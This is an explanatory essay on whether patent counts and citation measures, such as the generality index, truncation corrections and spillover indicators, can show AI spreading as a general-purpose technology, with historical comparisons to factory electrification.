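# Patent and Citation Evidence on Whether AI Is Spreading as a General-Purpose Technology

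## General-purpose technologies, patents and three meanings of diffusion

A general-purpose technology is one that many sectors of the economy use, that keeps improving for a long time, and that prompts inventions in the sectors that use it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. A number of economists think artificial intelligence (AI) is another, and some have tried to check by counting patents and tracing which later patents cite which earlier ones. Historians know that electricity remade manufacturing because they can look back on the factories and the productivity figures, but it is harder to tell whether AI is becoming a similar technology while the change is still happening.

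### The three criteria and the feedback loop

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992), which the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. They identified two features of these technologies, pervasive use and continued improvement, or "technological dynamism." They also argued that when the core technology improves, research in the industries that use it becomes more productive. In their example, electric motors cut factories' energy bills, and their flexible power also let engineers design better factories. Bresnahan's *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse* (2012) reduced the account to three criteria that much of the measurement work follows: the technology is widely used, is capable of ongoing technical improvement, and enables complementary innovation in the sectors that apply it.

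Wide use alone does not make a technology general-purpose. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the light bulb as an example. Nearly all work needs light, so cheap bulbs raised output per hour as they spread. Once the market was full, output per hour stayed higher, but its growth rate fell back to the earlier trend. The electric dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into current, had a longer effect because engineers kept improving it and manufacturers kept developing inventions that built on it.

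Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, describe this process as a loop. A university or a producing industry first shows that the technology is commercially viable. Firms in other industries then invent things that depend on it. Those inventions give the producers a larger market and a clearer idea of what users need, so they improve the core technology, which leads to another round of applications. A general-purpose technology repeatedly raises what an economy can make from its labour and capital, whereas an ordinary innovation raises it once, after which further investment in the innovation yields less and less.

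The loop is also why the label matters for policy. A firm that improves an electric motor earns what its customers pay for it, while the customers keep much of the value of the machines they build around it. A customer who invents such a machine strengthens the case for better motors, which helps every other industry that buys them, but nobody pays the customer for that help. Suppose, for illustration, that an improvement costs 100 million dollars to develop and is worth 30 million to each of ten industries. A producer that can collect only a quarter of that value would earn 75 million and drop the project, although the economy would have gained a net 200 million. Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, describe the 1995 result as a coordination problem that a decentralised market does not solve well.

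This argument for public support is strong only where the loop exists. Economists have called blockchain, 3D printing, nanotechnology and other technologies general-purpose, but Goldfarb and colleagues complain that such claims usually rest on wide use alone. Mislabeling a technology can also hurt firms, because sharing research with competitors can benefit a firm when the technology is general-purpose but give away an advantage when it is not. Most established tests need a decade or more of data, so even a correct answer may come too late to be of much use.

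Economists disagree about which technologies count as general-purpose. Baily and colleagues reproduce a list of sixteen, adapted from Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, that runs from the domestication of plants to the internet. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, looked at lists of this kind and worried that the concept "may be getting out of hand". They wrote that history may be too short to hold so many separate revolutions, and that some entries may be branches of a deeper breakthrough. AI, too, may be one technology or several. A later review, *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Applications and Controversy*, defines the category by technical characteristics, not economy-wide effects. Under that definition, AI could qualify even if productivity grew slowly for a decade, and a high score on a patent index would not imply growth. The review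 also argues that many existing tests rest on a misreading of what the theory predicts or what a test can establish.

### Why the benefits come late

Electricity reached American factories decades before it raised their output much. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how manufacturers used it in the meantime. In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel turned iron shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop the whole plant. Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, and for years they just replaced the engine with a motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms and another drove 500, still through shafts and belts.

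Engineers then moved to "group drive", in which each cluster of machines had its own motor and a short shaft, and later to "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. David and Wright describe how unit drive allowed single-storey plants with lighter walls, since nothing heavy hung from the roof any longer. Managers could place machines in the order of the work and rearrange one department without shutting down the rest.

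By Devine's figures, steam engines supplied about 80 percent of the capacity for driving machinery around 1900, and electric motors supplied about 78 percent in 1929. Productivity growth picked up late in this shift. David and Wright found that manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year for some three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

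According to David and Wright, the main reason for the delay was that the old plants still worked. A factory built around shafts and belts was a sunk cost, and scrapping it was not profitable until investment conditions improved in the 1920s. Electricity from central power stations also became much cheaper in real terms only after 1914–1917. Electricity was not the only cause of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than a decade before, and employers had reorganised work and hiring in response. David and Wright attribute the pace of the 1920s to the combination of electrification and these labour changes.

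An economist looking at productivity statistics in 1910 would therefore have seen very little effect from electricity, 27 years after the first factory motor. Patent records can provide earlier evidence because inventors had to devise the motors, controls and machine tools before factories could gain from them, and inventors often patent their work.

### What a patent is and what it records

A patent is an exclusive right to an invention. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, the owner decides who may make, use or sell the invention, generally for 20 years from the filing date and only in the country or region that granted the patent. In exchange, the applicant must describe the invention clearly enough for a person of ordinary skill in the field to reproduce it. Patent offices publish these descriptions, and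 economists have studied them for decades.

Patent applicants are usually companies, though universities, government bodies and individuals also apply. The OECD's *Patent Statistics Manual* (2009) describes the application process. The application lists claims, which define what the applicant wants exclusive rights over. The patent office appoints an examiner who knows the technical field. The examiner searches earlier patents and scientific literature, then decides whether the invention is new, whether a skilled person would have found it obvious, and whether industry could use it.

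No office grants a worldwide patent. A firm that wants protection in the United States, Japan and Europe needs a patent in each, so a single invention can produce several documents. Analysts therefore group filings for the same invention into a patent family and count the family once. Counting each filing separately distorts the figures. According to the OECD, about three-quarters of the references in European Patent Office documents are to documents from other offices, so a researcher who counts only references to European documents will underestimate the influence of European inventions.

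Patent offices also assign each invention to one or more patent classes, which are broad or narrow technical categories. The American system had about 400 main classes and more than 120,000 subclasses when Hall and Trajtenberg described it. Most recent research uses the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), which the American and European offices jointly run. A patent on a neural network that reads X-ray images might have one class for computing and another for medical imaging.

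Patents also cite earlier work. If patent B cites patent A, then A is existing knowledge that B builds on and cannot claim. The link is a backward citation for B and a forward citation for A. Hall and Trajtenberg treat these links as a possible "paper trail" for spillovers, which occur when others use knowledge from one inventor or field without paying its full value. When an invention receives forward citations from many patent classes, inventors in many fields have probably drawn on it. The generality index measures how widely those citations are spread across classes.

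Inventors do not choose all the citations in their patents. American law requires applicants to disclose the earlier work they know of, but the examiner makes the final decision on which citations to include. According to the OECD, examiners add about 95 percent of the citations in European and international filings, and they aim for a short list. American patents from applications filed between 1991 and 2001 cited about eleven earlier patents each, compared with about four for European patents. Because practices differ, counts from different offices are not comparable. Some citations link inventors who had never heard of each other's work, so a single citation is weak evidence that knowledge passed from one to the other.

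Patent records also arrive with a delay, because statisticians cannot count an application until it is published. In the U.S. Code, *35 USC 122* requires the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) to publish an application promptly after 18 months from its earliest filing date, and the European and Japanese offices use the same interval. Applicants have twelve months after a first filing to apply in other countries while keeping the original date, and the remaining months give the office time to search earlier work and prepare the document. Under the rules in USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication*, an applicant who certifies that the invention will not be the subject of a foreign filing that requires publication can ask the office to keep the application secret. The public then sees the document only if the office grants the patent.

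Citations take even longer to appear, because one inventor generally has to publish before another can cite the work. Suppose a laboratory filed for a patent on a new way to train neural networks in January 2024, and the application was published around July 2025. A tractor maker built on the method and filed its own application in August. That application will be published early in 2027, three years after the laboratory's filing, and will be the first sign in the patent record that the method has reached farm machinery. A researcher who relies on citations in granted American patents may have to wait until 2028, if the patent office takes 31 months, its average in 2006.

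### Three meanings of diffusion

"Diffusion" can mean that inventors build on an idea, that people use a product, or that more actors gain a given capability. These processes can happen at very different speeds, and evidence of one may be weak evidence of another.

Knowledge diffusion is the spread of an idea among inventors. The transformer, a neural-network design from 2017 that underlies most of today's language models, can spread this way. If engineers at a chemical company adapt it to predict how a compound will react and patent the result, knowledge has passed from computing into chemistry. Patent citations relate most directly to this kind of diffusion because each one links an invention to an earlier one.

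Adoption is the use of a product by people or firms. Baily and colleagues chart downloads of the ChatGPT app and three rival apps. An accountant who downloads the app to draft letters has adopted AI without inventing anything, so the patent record does not change. Goldfarb and colleagues count this failure to capture adoption among the main limits of patent-based tests, since a general-purpose technology must be widely used as well as lead to further innovation.

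Capability spread occurs when more actors become able to do something, whether or not they do it. It matters most for dangerous capabilities, meaning AI abilities that could help cause severe harm, such as skilled cyberattack. Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. If the model can find software flaws and write code to exploit them, a small criminal group gains that ability as soon as it runs the model. The group has no reason to patent anything and may never appear in sales figures or surveys. A few such groups could do more harm than millions of ordinary users, so a measure that tracks adoption well could miss the most important cases of capability spread.

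## How breadth and spillover are calculated from citations

Patent tests for a general-purpose technology mostly start with breadth, the range of fields that cite a patent. Economists usually summarise breadth in one number, the generality index. They add other indicators for what the index leaves out, such as whether the citing inventions led to further inventions.

### The generality index

The economists Trajtenberg, Jaffe and Henderson proposed the index in 1997, and Hall and Trajtenberg later used it to search American patents for general-purpose technologies. The calculation starts with one patent and its forward citations. Sort the citations by the patent class of the citing patent, work out each class's share of the total, square the shares, add them up and subtract the sum from one:

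G = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here s₁ is the share of citations from the first class, s₂ the share from the second, and so on through all n classes. The sum of the squared shares is the Herfindahl index, which economists also use to measure how much a few firms dominate a market.

Suppose ten later patents cite a patent on a battery controller for electric cars. Five are in the class for road vehicles, three in workshop tools and two in garden tools. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their squares, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, add up to 0.38, so G is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. If the patent office had put workshop and garden tools in one class, the split would be five and five and G would be 0.50, although the invention and its influence would be the same.

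G is also the chance that two citations drawn at random, with the first put back before the second is drawn, come from different classes. It is zero when every citation comes from one class. It cannot exceed 0.50 with two classes or 0.90 with ten.

G depends only on shares, so it doesn't reflect how many citations a patent has. Graham and Iacopetta (2008), in *Nanotechnology and the Emergence of a General Purpose Technology*, compare a patent with 100 citations split 20 and 80 to one with 200 citations split 40 and 160. Both score 0.32 (the paper prints 0.42, an arithmetic error). A patent can therefore have a high index and very little influence. Hall and Trajtenberg dealt with this by keeping only patents with more than three times the citations of the patent at the 99th percentile, which left 780 out of nearly 2.8 million. These averaged about 205 citations each.

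### Patents with few citations

Most patents have far fewer than 205 citations. The index is undefined for a patent with no citations, always zero for a patent with one, and usually too low for a patent with a few. If an invention interests inventors in ten fields but has only three citations, at least seven of those fields will not be represented.

Bronwyn Hall worked out the size of this error in an appendix to a paper on a public database of American patents, by Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2001), *The NBER Patent Citations Data File*. Hall treats each citation as an independent draw, in which class j comes up with probability pⱼ. The true index is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. With N citations, the expected square of the number from class j is N·pⱼ + N(N−1)·pⱼ². Dividing by N² and adding up over the classes shows that the measured index is on average (N−1)/N of the true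 one. The correction reverses this:

corrected G = G × N/(N−1)

For the battery controller, N is ten, so the correction raises the index from 0.62 to 0.69, or from 0.50 to 0.56 with merged classes. The error shrinks quickly as citations accumulate. If the true index is 0.80, the uncorrected figure will average 0.53 for patents with three citations, 0.72 for patents with ten and 0.79 for patents with a hundred.

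The corrected index is right on average but can be badly wrong for a single patent. If a patent has two citations from different classes, its raw index is 0.50 and its corrected index is 1.0, the highest possible score. If both citations come from the same class, the corrected index is zero. Among a hundred patents with two citations each and a true index of 0.62, about 62 will score 1.0 and 38 will score zero, so the average is correct even though every individual score is wrong. Ranking patents by the corrected index without requiring a minimum number of citations will put barely cited patents at the top.

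Hall cautions that the correction takes the number of citations as given, so it may not hold precisely if broadly useful patents also attract more citations, as one would expect with a general-purpose technology.

### Why recent patents look narrow

Truncation is the undercount of citations to recent patents, which have had little time to be cited. It matters a great deal for AI because many of the relevant patents are recent.

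Hall and Trajtenberg had citations from patents granted up to 2002. In their data, average generality began to fall steeply for patents with application dates around 1993 to 1995, just as citations per patent also began to fall. They judged the fall in generality to be an artifact. From an estimated curve of citation delays, they found that over half of the citations a patent ever receives arrive within six years of its application. At that rate, a patent application from late 2020 would have drawn only a little over half of its citations by late 2026, and some of those would not yet be visible because the citing applications were unpublished.

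Six years may be too short. After removing the effects of growth in patenting and in citing, the 2001 paper estimated that computing and communications patents receive 41 percent of their 35-year citations within six years, while drug and medical patents receive only 27 percent. Computing patents reach half of their citations during the eighth year, and medical patents during the twelfth. Both papers rely on patents from before 2000, so neither shows how quickly AI patents are cited.

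Truncation makes a patent look narrow partly by reducing its number of citations, which Hall's correction addresses. It also changes which citations are counted, as Hall and colleagues suggest that citations from neighbouring fields tend to come sooner than those from distant ones. After a few years, for example, the battery controller might have three citations from road vehicles and one from workshop tools, giving a raw index of 0.375 and a corrected index of 0.50. A few years later, when all ten citations have arrived, the corrected index is 0.69. The earlier correction adjusted for the small number of citations but could not account for garden-tool makers who had yet to file. In the 2001 data, the corrected series still declined for the newest patents, though less steeply than the raw series.

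A simple remedy is to count citations over the same length of time for every patent. *Classifying Patents Based on their Semantic Content* (2016) uses only the citations from the first five years after application. As a result, patents from the latest five years have no score, and inventions that spread slowly look narrower than they are. Citation counts are still hard to compare across decades. The average American patent made about five citations in 1975 and more than ten by the late 1990s, partly because examiners became able to search a computerised file.

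Hall and colleagues describe another remedy, which is to divide a patent's citations by the average for patents of the same year. A patent with 11 citations in a group that averages 10 then counts the same as one with 22 in a group that averages 20. This removes truncation, but it also removes any real difference between years in how influential their inventions were.

A researcher can instead use the estimated delays to project a lifetime total. A computing patent with ten citations after five years has received about a third of its total, so the projection is about 29. For a medical patent the projection is 46. This assumes that citations will keep arriving at the same pace as in the past. It also estimates only the number of missing citations, but calculating a generality index requires knowing which classes they will come from.

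### Which classes to count

The merged tool classes showed that the index rises as the classification gets finer. The problem is worse when the classification is fine in some fields and coarse in others. Hall and Trajtenberg point out that the American system of the time had a long series of chemical classes that were essentially one large class, while some branches of physics had a single class. A chemical invention could therefore collect citations from many classes that were all within chemistry.

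They calculated the index with five classifications to see how much this mattered.

| Classification | Number of groups | What the groups are |
|---|---|---|
| US patent class | about 400 | the patent office's main categories |
| Technology subcategory | 36 | larger groups that economists made from the US classes |
| International Patent Classification | about 1,200 | main classes of the international system |
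| Industry of manufacture | 37 | industries that would make the invention |
| Industry of use | 37 | industries that would use the invention |

The last two come closest to the economic idea. Economists want to know how many industries use a technology. A chip that steers a combine harvester, for example, is made by the electronics industry but used in agriculture. Patents do not list the industry of use, so Hall and Trajtenberg had to infer it from a conversion table based on the judgments of Canadian examiners between 1990 and 1993. Because those examiners saw few software or internet patents, the table works poorly for such patents.

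The five versions of the index do not agree closely. Across the 780 highly cited patents, the index by US class had a correlation of 0.56 with the index by International Patent Classification (1 would mean they moved in perfect step, 0 that they were unrelated), and only 0.14 with the index by industry of use. A patent that looks general by one of those last two measures may well look ordinary by the other, so a finding that depends on a single classification deserves little trust.

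Hall and Trajtenberg suggest weighting the index so that citations from related classes count for less, with weights based on how often one class cites another. G is the chance that two random citations come from different classes, so for the battery controller it equals the sum of the chances for each pair of classes: 0.30 for vehicles and workshop tools, 0.20 for vehicles and garden tools, and 0.12 for the two kinds of tools. If the two tool classes cite each other so often that a researcher counts them as half as distant as the other pairs, the last term falls to 0.06 and the index falls from 0.62 to 0.56. Merging the two tool classes would lower it to 0.50.

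*Classifying Patents Based on their Semantic Content* groups patents by the words in them instead of by the examiners' categories. Each patent receives a probability of belonging to each text-based class, and the index is calculated from those probabilities. This avoids relying on the patent office's classification habits, but shared vocabulary is also an imperfect guide to shared technology, and the researcher has to choose how finely to divide the classes.

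### One patent or a whole technology

So far the index has described single patents. To describe a whole technology, a researcher can either average the index over all its patents or pool all the citations to them and calculate one index. The two methods can give very different results.

Suppose that a technology consists of two patents. Ten vehicle patents cite the first and ten farm-machinery patents cite the second. Each patent is cited from only one class, so each has an index of zero, and the average is also zero. The pooled citations split evenly between two classes, so the pooled index is 0.50. The average measures how broad the typical invention is, while the pooled index measures how broad the technology is as a whole, even if each invention is narrow. Either could be relevant to a general-purpose technology, which may spread through a few inventions that everyone builds on or through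 thousands of specialised ones.

Because the pooled index rests on many citations, Hall's correction hardly changes it. With 1,000 citations, the multiplier is 1.001. However, a few heavily cited patents can dominate the index, since one patent with 500 citations outweighs a hundred patents with three each. Collections that span many fields also score higher. In *Measuring artificial intelligence*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022) calculated a pooled index for several sets of AI patents and for all American patents together. The full set scored higher than any AI set, as expected, since it includes every field.

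Hötte and colleagues therefore also counted how many different classes cite the average patent in each set, and found that the AI patents had more citing classes than patents in general. This count is easier to explain than an index, but it doesn't reflect how citations are divided among classes. A patent with 96 citations from one class and one from each of four others has five citing classes, the same as a patent with 20 from each of five, but their generality indices are 0.08 and 0.80. The count also rises with the number of citations, so truncation lowers it too.

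Hötte and colleagues leave out citations between patents in the same class to isolate use in other fields, which can raise or lower the index. If the battery controller is itself a road-vehicle patent, dropping the five vehicle citations leaves three from one class and two from another, and the index falls from 0.62 to 0.48. For a patent with 90 citations from its own class and five from each of two others, the index is 0.185 with all citations counted and 0.50 without the 90. The patent then looks fairly general, although 90% of its citations came from its own class. An index without same-class citations shows how evenly the outside citations are spread, so a reader also needs the share of citations that come from outside.

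Same-class citations are also useful evidence. Hall and Trajtenberg expect a general-purpose technology to receive many of them, because engineers keep improving the core technology and cite its earlier versions.

### Indicators of improvement and follow-on invention

The generality index and the count of citing classes are proxies for the first criterion, wide use. The most common indicator of the second, continued improvement, is growth in the technology's own patents. Hötte and colleagues measure this growth from year to year, so a rise from 1,000 patents to 1,150 is a growth rate of 0.15. This indicator can mislead because patenting in general grows. American and foreign inventors together filed about 65,000 successful applications a year in the United States up to 1983 and almost 140,000 in the mid-1990s, so a technology whose patents doubled over that period was only keeping up with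 the overall increase. More patents also don't necessarily mean a better product, because firms sometimes file many patents on small variations.

The third criterion, that a technology prompts inventions in the sectors that use it, is the hardest to measure, and researchers have tried several indicators.

**Citations to the citing patents.** If an invention opened up a line of work, the patents that cite it should themselves attract citations. The researcher calculates the average number of citations that the citing patents have received. If the ten patents that cite the battery controller have 40 citations between them, the average is four. Hall and Trajtenberg also averaged the generality of the citing patents, to see whether they were broad as well.

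This measure suffers from truncation twice, because the first generation has to appear before the second can cite it. If it takes three years for a citation to become public, the second generation will take about six. The measure also favours fields in which patents generally receive many citations. In the 2001 data, computing and communications patents received up to 12 each, about twice as many as mechanical patents. An invention whose users work in computing will therefore tend to score higher than one whose users build pumps, even if it helped its users no more.

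**Growth of the citing classes.** The researcher calculates how fast patenting is growing in each citing patent's class and averages the rates. If patents in road vehicles are growing by 10 percent a year and patents in both tool classes by 2 percent, the battery controller's average is 6 percent. A high average suggests a burst of invention in the sectors that use the technology.

The burst may have another cause. Hall and Trajtenberg note that from the mid-1980s, some large semiconductor firms built up their patent portfolios to fend off lawsuits and bargain over licences. The industry's patent classes grew quickly, so any technology it cited would have seemed to spur more innovation. The calculation cannot distinguish a technology that made a field grow from one that was merely used in a growing field.

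Citation lag is the average number of years between a patent and the patents that cite it. Researchers compare it with the average for patents from the same year. A general-purpose technology takes a long time to spread through the economy, so its patents might be cited later than others. Long lags do not directly measure any of the three criteria, but they are a sign of the slow adjustment that historians saw with electricity.

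Hall and Trajtenberg found that selecting patents by long citation lags alone mostly picks out old, slow-moving technologies such as packaging. The only highly cited computing patent with long lags was a 1976 Siemens patent on computer architecture, with an average lag of 23 years. It received essentially no citations before it expired in 1994 and more than 200 afterward. Truncation also affects lags particularly strongly, because the missing citations are the late ones. In Hötte and colleagues' data, which end in 2019, the average lag is more than 13 years for AI patents from the 1990s and a little over four for those from the 2010s. The drop reflects the end of the data and need not mean that inventors now take up AI faster.

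**Co-classification.** Complementarity is how readily a technology combines with others. Researchers often measure it by counting the classes assigned to a patent, without using citations. An X-ray patent classed under computing and medical imaging has a count of two. For a set of patents, researchers can use the average number of classes per patent or the share of all existing classes that appear at least once.

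The share depends heavily on how many patents are in the set. Hötte and colleagues compared a set of about 54,000 AI patents with another of 595,000, and the larger set would probably touch more classes even if its patents were no more varied. The average per patent avoids this problem and, unlike all the citation measures, is available as soon as the patent is published. But it shows only what the inventor combined in the original design, and later inventors may never combine the invention with anything else.

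### A separate test of innovation spawning

Graham and Iacopetta argued that whether a technology is widely used and whether it prompts invention are separate questions, though many studies treat a high generality index as evidence of both. They designed a test for whether it prompts invention. For each patent class, they calculate r, the share of all patents granted in a period that cite at least one patent from the technology. If nine of the 100 patents granted in a class cite a nanotechnology patent, r is 0.09.

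The difference between r and the generality index is clearest when fields vary in size. A technology might receive ten citations, five from a class that produced 10,000 patents and five from a class that produced 50. Its generality index is 0.50, with both classes weighted equally. But r is 0.0005 in the first class and 0.10 in the second, because almost none of the patents in the large class cite the technology, while a tenth of those in the small class do.

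Graham and Iacopetta calculated r for each of 424 American patent classes in three periods. They then ranked the classes from lowest r to highest and plotted the values at each tenth of the ranking, with more detail for the top 5 percent. These "knowledge dissemination curves" show whether a technology matters to a few classes or to many, and whether its influence is growing. Graham and Iacopetta drew the curves for nanotechnology, information technology and the combustion engine, which they included as a comparison because it was used mainly in cars.

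The curves rose for all three, including the combustion engine, for which the economists had expected a flat or falling curve. One possible reason is that inventors everywhere were borrowing more from other fields. Another is that citations per patent doubled between 1975 and the late 1990s, which would have raised r for almost any technology. If any given citation has a 2 percent chance of pointing to a combustion engine patent, a patent with five citations has a 9.6 percent chance of citing at least one, and a patent with ten has an 18.3 percent chance. A rising curve is therefore weak evidence without a comparison technology.

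Heavy patenting also inflates r, because a field with more patents offers more to cite. Graham and Iacopetta estimated that correcting for this in information technology would lower their curve by at most 25 percent. They reached that figure by assuming that easy patenting explained half of an observed gap in citation habits, so it is an informed guess.

### Networks of fields

A general-purpose technology is rarely one invention. Electricity reached factories through a long series of patents on generators, motors, wiring and controls, any one of which might look unremarkable on its own. Koutroumpis, Leiponen and Thomas (2016) therefore study whole fields of technology in *Invention Machines*, looking for fields that help inventors in many others.

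Breadth and spillover are calculated from a table of citations from each field to each other field. Each row contains the citations that one field makes, and each column contains the citations that one field receives.

| Citing field | To computing | To medicine | To farm machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 800 | 10 | 5 |
| Medicine | 90 | 400 | 1 |
| Farm machinery | 60 | 2 | 150 |

Computing receives 150 citations from the other two fields and makes only 15 to them, so knowledge seems to flow mostly from computing to the other fields. Medicine makes more citations to computing than farm machinery does, but after dividing by each citing field's total citations, computing's share is 18 percent for medicine and 28 percent for farm machinery. Citations from many other fields are a proxy for a field's wide use, and a high or rising share of other fields' citations is a proxy for complementary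 invention.

Koutroumpis and colleagues built their network from a European Patent Office database with 90 million patents from about 160 offices. Raw citation counts mix real influence with differences in record-keeping, so they estimated a statistical model of the number of citations each patent receives. The model adjusts for the year and the patent office, because citations have become more common and offices cite differently, and for the size of the patent family, because an invention with patents in several countries is more visible. It also adjusts for the number of patents and citations in the field, the citations that examiners add and the number of claims. With these adjustments, the model estimates how many citations a patent from a particular field and year attracts, other things being equal. Citation counts dropped quickly for patents after 2000, so they ended their results there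 and lost more than a third of the sample.

Adjustments like these can remove some of what the researcher wants to measure. If a field has many patents because it is unusually useful, adjusting for its size hides part of that usefulness. Hall and colleagues faced the same problem when they adjusted citations by year and field, and concluded that they could not tell from the data alone which differences are real.

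When patents belong to several fields, a citation network can also mistakenly attribute the influence of a general-purpose technology to a field that uses it. In Koutroumpis and colleagues' results, the analysis of biological materials seemed to gain influence after the 1980s, but many of its most cited patents also belonged to digital communications and data processing. Biological analysis had adopted digital technology, and the citations probably reflected the digital part.

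Missing data are also harder to allow for in a network than in a simple count, where they can only lower the total. The CD index, for example, rates how far a patent displaces earlier work by comparing later patents that cite only that patent with later patents that also cite its predecessors. *Towards Measuring Disruptive Innovation Across Countries* (2026) derives the effect of having only part of the record, such as the American office's documents. If a later patent built on both the new patent and its predecessor, but the citation to the predecessor is missing, the new patent looks more disruptive than it was. Other gaps lower the score, so the researcher cannot know in advance whether the score is too high or too low.

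### Combining the indicators

Hall and Trajtenberg found that their measures gave contradictory results individually, so they looked for patents that did well on several. From the 780 highly cited patents, they selected those in the top fifth for generality, for the average generality of their citing patents, and for the growth of their own class over the following five years. They repeated the selection with each of the five classifications.

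A patent that passes all three tests is a better candidate than one that passes only one, since a packaging patent with an odd spread of citations will probably not be in a fast-growing class. But some patents will nearly always pass a rule based on rankings. Even if the three rankings were unrelated, one patent in 125 would be in the top fifth of all of them, which is about six of the 780 for each classification. The number of patents that pass is therefore weak evidence by itself, and a researcher has to check whether they belong to technologies that are also general-purpose according to other evidence.

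## What patent records capture and what they leave out

The generality index and the other citation measures assume that a citation marks knowledge passing from one inventor to another, and that inventors patent enough of their work for the patents to represent the rest. Surveys and a natural experiment partly support the first assumption. The second is weaker for AI, because some leading developers file very few patents and many people who build on their models have no patent to cite.

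### Asking the inventors

In *Knowledge Spillovers and Patent Citations*, Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty compared patent citations with what inventors remembered. They got the idea from a research manager who said he couldn't let them talk to his scientists but couldn't stop them from writing to the addresses on the scientists' patents.

Researchers surveyed inventors with patents from 1993 and received 166 replies. Each questionnaire covered three earlier patents, two of which the inventor's own patent had cited. The third was a placebo from the same class and year as one of the other two, and the researchers presented it as cited too. Answers about the placebo show how often people report a connection out of politeness or faulty memory.

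In about 38 percent of the answers on real citations, the inventor had learned of the earlier invention before or during their own work. In about a third, the inventor learned of it only after essentially finishing, and in slightly under a third, the inventor had not heard of it until the questionnaire arrived. Only about 18 percent had talked with the earlier inventor or seen a presentation or demonstration, while almost 40 percent came across the invention through their own patent application. Still, just under half gave the real citations low ratings for familiarity, while over 80 percent gave the placebo the lowest possible rating.

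Jaffe and colleagues concluded that about a quarter of citations reflect a fairly clear spillover, another quarter a possible one, and half none. They combined the inventors' answers into a spillover score, which was higher when the two inventors lived in the same state and when the earlier patent had many citations. Neither pattern appeared for the placebo patents, so the answers were probably not just guesses. But the sample is small, and its patents predate almost all modern AI.

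*Beyond the front page* (Verluise, Cristelli and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that doesn't depend on memory. It repeats a study by Balsmeier and colleagues of 1,621 patents on which one co-inventor died between the application and the grant. The co-inventors lived in different places, so a shortage of citations near the dead inventor's home, compared with the survivors' homes, reflects the loss of someone who could have explained the invention. The shortage was 15 to 25 percent within 30 miles and faded at around 60 miles. At least some citations therefore depend on people learning from one another.

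### Who adds the citations

In 2001 the American patent office began to mark which citations came from examiners. Alcácer and Gittelman (2006), in *Patent Citations as a Measure of Knowledge Flows*, used these records to find that examiners inserted two-thirds of the citations on the average patent. Their earlier draft, *How do I know what you know?* (2004), covers 442,839 patents with 5.4 million citations and also reports that examiners made 40 percent of all citations taken together.

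Both numbers are right, but they differ because some applicants list many more citations than others. Suppose one patent has 60 citations, six of them from the examiner, and another has four, all from the examiner. Examiners supplied 10 of the 64 citations, or 16 percent, but the average of the two patents' examiner shares is 55 percent. In the real data, examiners supplied every citation on about 40 percent of patents.

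Examiners add a larger share of citations in electronics, communications and computing, and for firms with large patent portfolios, according to Jaffe and de Rassenfosse (2016), in *Patent Citation Data in Social Science Research*. Many AI patents fit both descriptions. At the European Patent Office, where examiners add most citations, inventors added more than 20 percent of them in organic chemistry but only 4 percent in information technology.

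Even a citation from the applicant may not come from the inventor. Verluise and colleagues surveyed American patent attorneys, who estimated that inventors supply only 20 to 29 percent of the references that applicants list. If applicants provide a third of the citations on an average patent, inventors supply fewer than one in ten of all its citations. Inventors will know more of the cited works than they supply, since an attorney may list something the inventor has already read.

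Examiners' citations are still useful for judging a patent's value. Jaffe and de Rassenfosse report that these citations are much better than applicants' citations at predicting whether owners will pay to renew a patent. A heavily cited AI patent may therefore be important even if few of the citing inventors learned anything from it.

### When averaging works

Jaffe and colleagues argue that citations are a useful but noisy signal. One citation may mean nothing, but a field that cites AI patents a thousand times has probably drawn more on AI than a field that cites them ten times. Jaffe and de Rassenfosse describe a study by Benson and Magee that offers some support for this view. Among 28 fields with measurable performance, such as watts per dollar for solar panels, those whose patents received more citations improved faster over the following ten years.

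Averaging removes citation errors only if they are spread across fields in the same proportions as genuine citations. Suppose inventors make 100 genuine citations to a set of AI patents, 80 from computing and 20 from medicine, which gives a generality index of 0.32. If examiners and attorneys add 100 empty citations in the same proportions, the index stays at 0.32. If all 100 come from computing, the index falls to 0.18, and a larger sample with the same bias won't correct it.

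Alcácer and Gittelman found that examiners were more likely than applicants to cite technologically close patents, which would make an invention's influence look narrower than it was. However, many of the differences they measured between examiners and applicants were too small to matter much.

A larger problem is that some applicants cite far too much. Kuhn, Younge and Marco (2020), in *Patent citations reexamined*, found that 46.8 percent of references in recent years came from the fewer than 5 percent of patents that cited more than 100 earlier ones. Examiners told them that reviewing more than 100 citations in the time available is extremely difficult. Crouch (2022), a patent scholar, also noted that the average number of references had grown tremendously while the median had not. A comment on Crouch's site suggests one reason is that patent owners in lawsuits often submit every document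 the defendant produced, then submit them all again with their follow-up applications.

Reusing a reference list repeats its errors in each new application. If a medical-pump maker's lawyers cite the battery controller, which has ten citations and an index of 0.62, in several follow-up applications, the index could move in either direction. Three such citations would raise it to 0.72, because medicine would look like a new field that uses the invention. Twenty would lower it to 0.51, because most citations would then come from medicine. Counting each citing patent family once removes much of the distortion.

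Kuhn and colleagues compared the wording of citing and cited patents and found that the two had become considerably less similar on average. They then repeated several well-known studies and concluded that outdated assumptions about citations had misled the field. Researchers comparing AI with electricity or early computing therefore can't assume that a citation means the same thing in each period.

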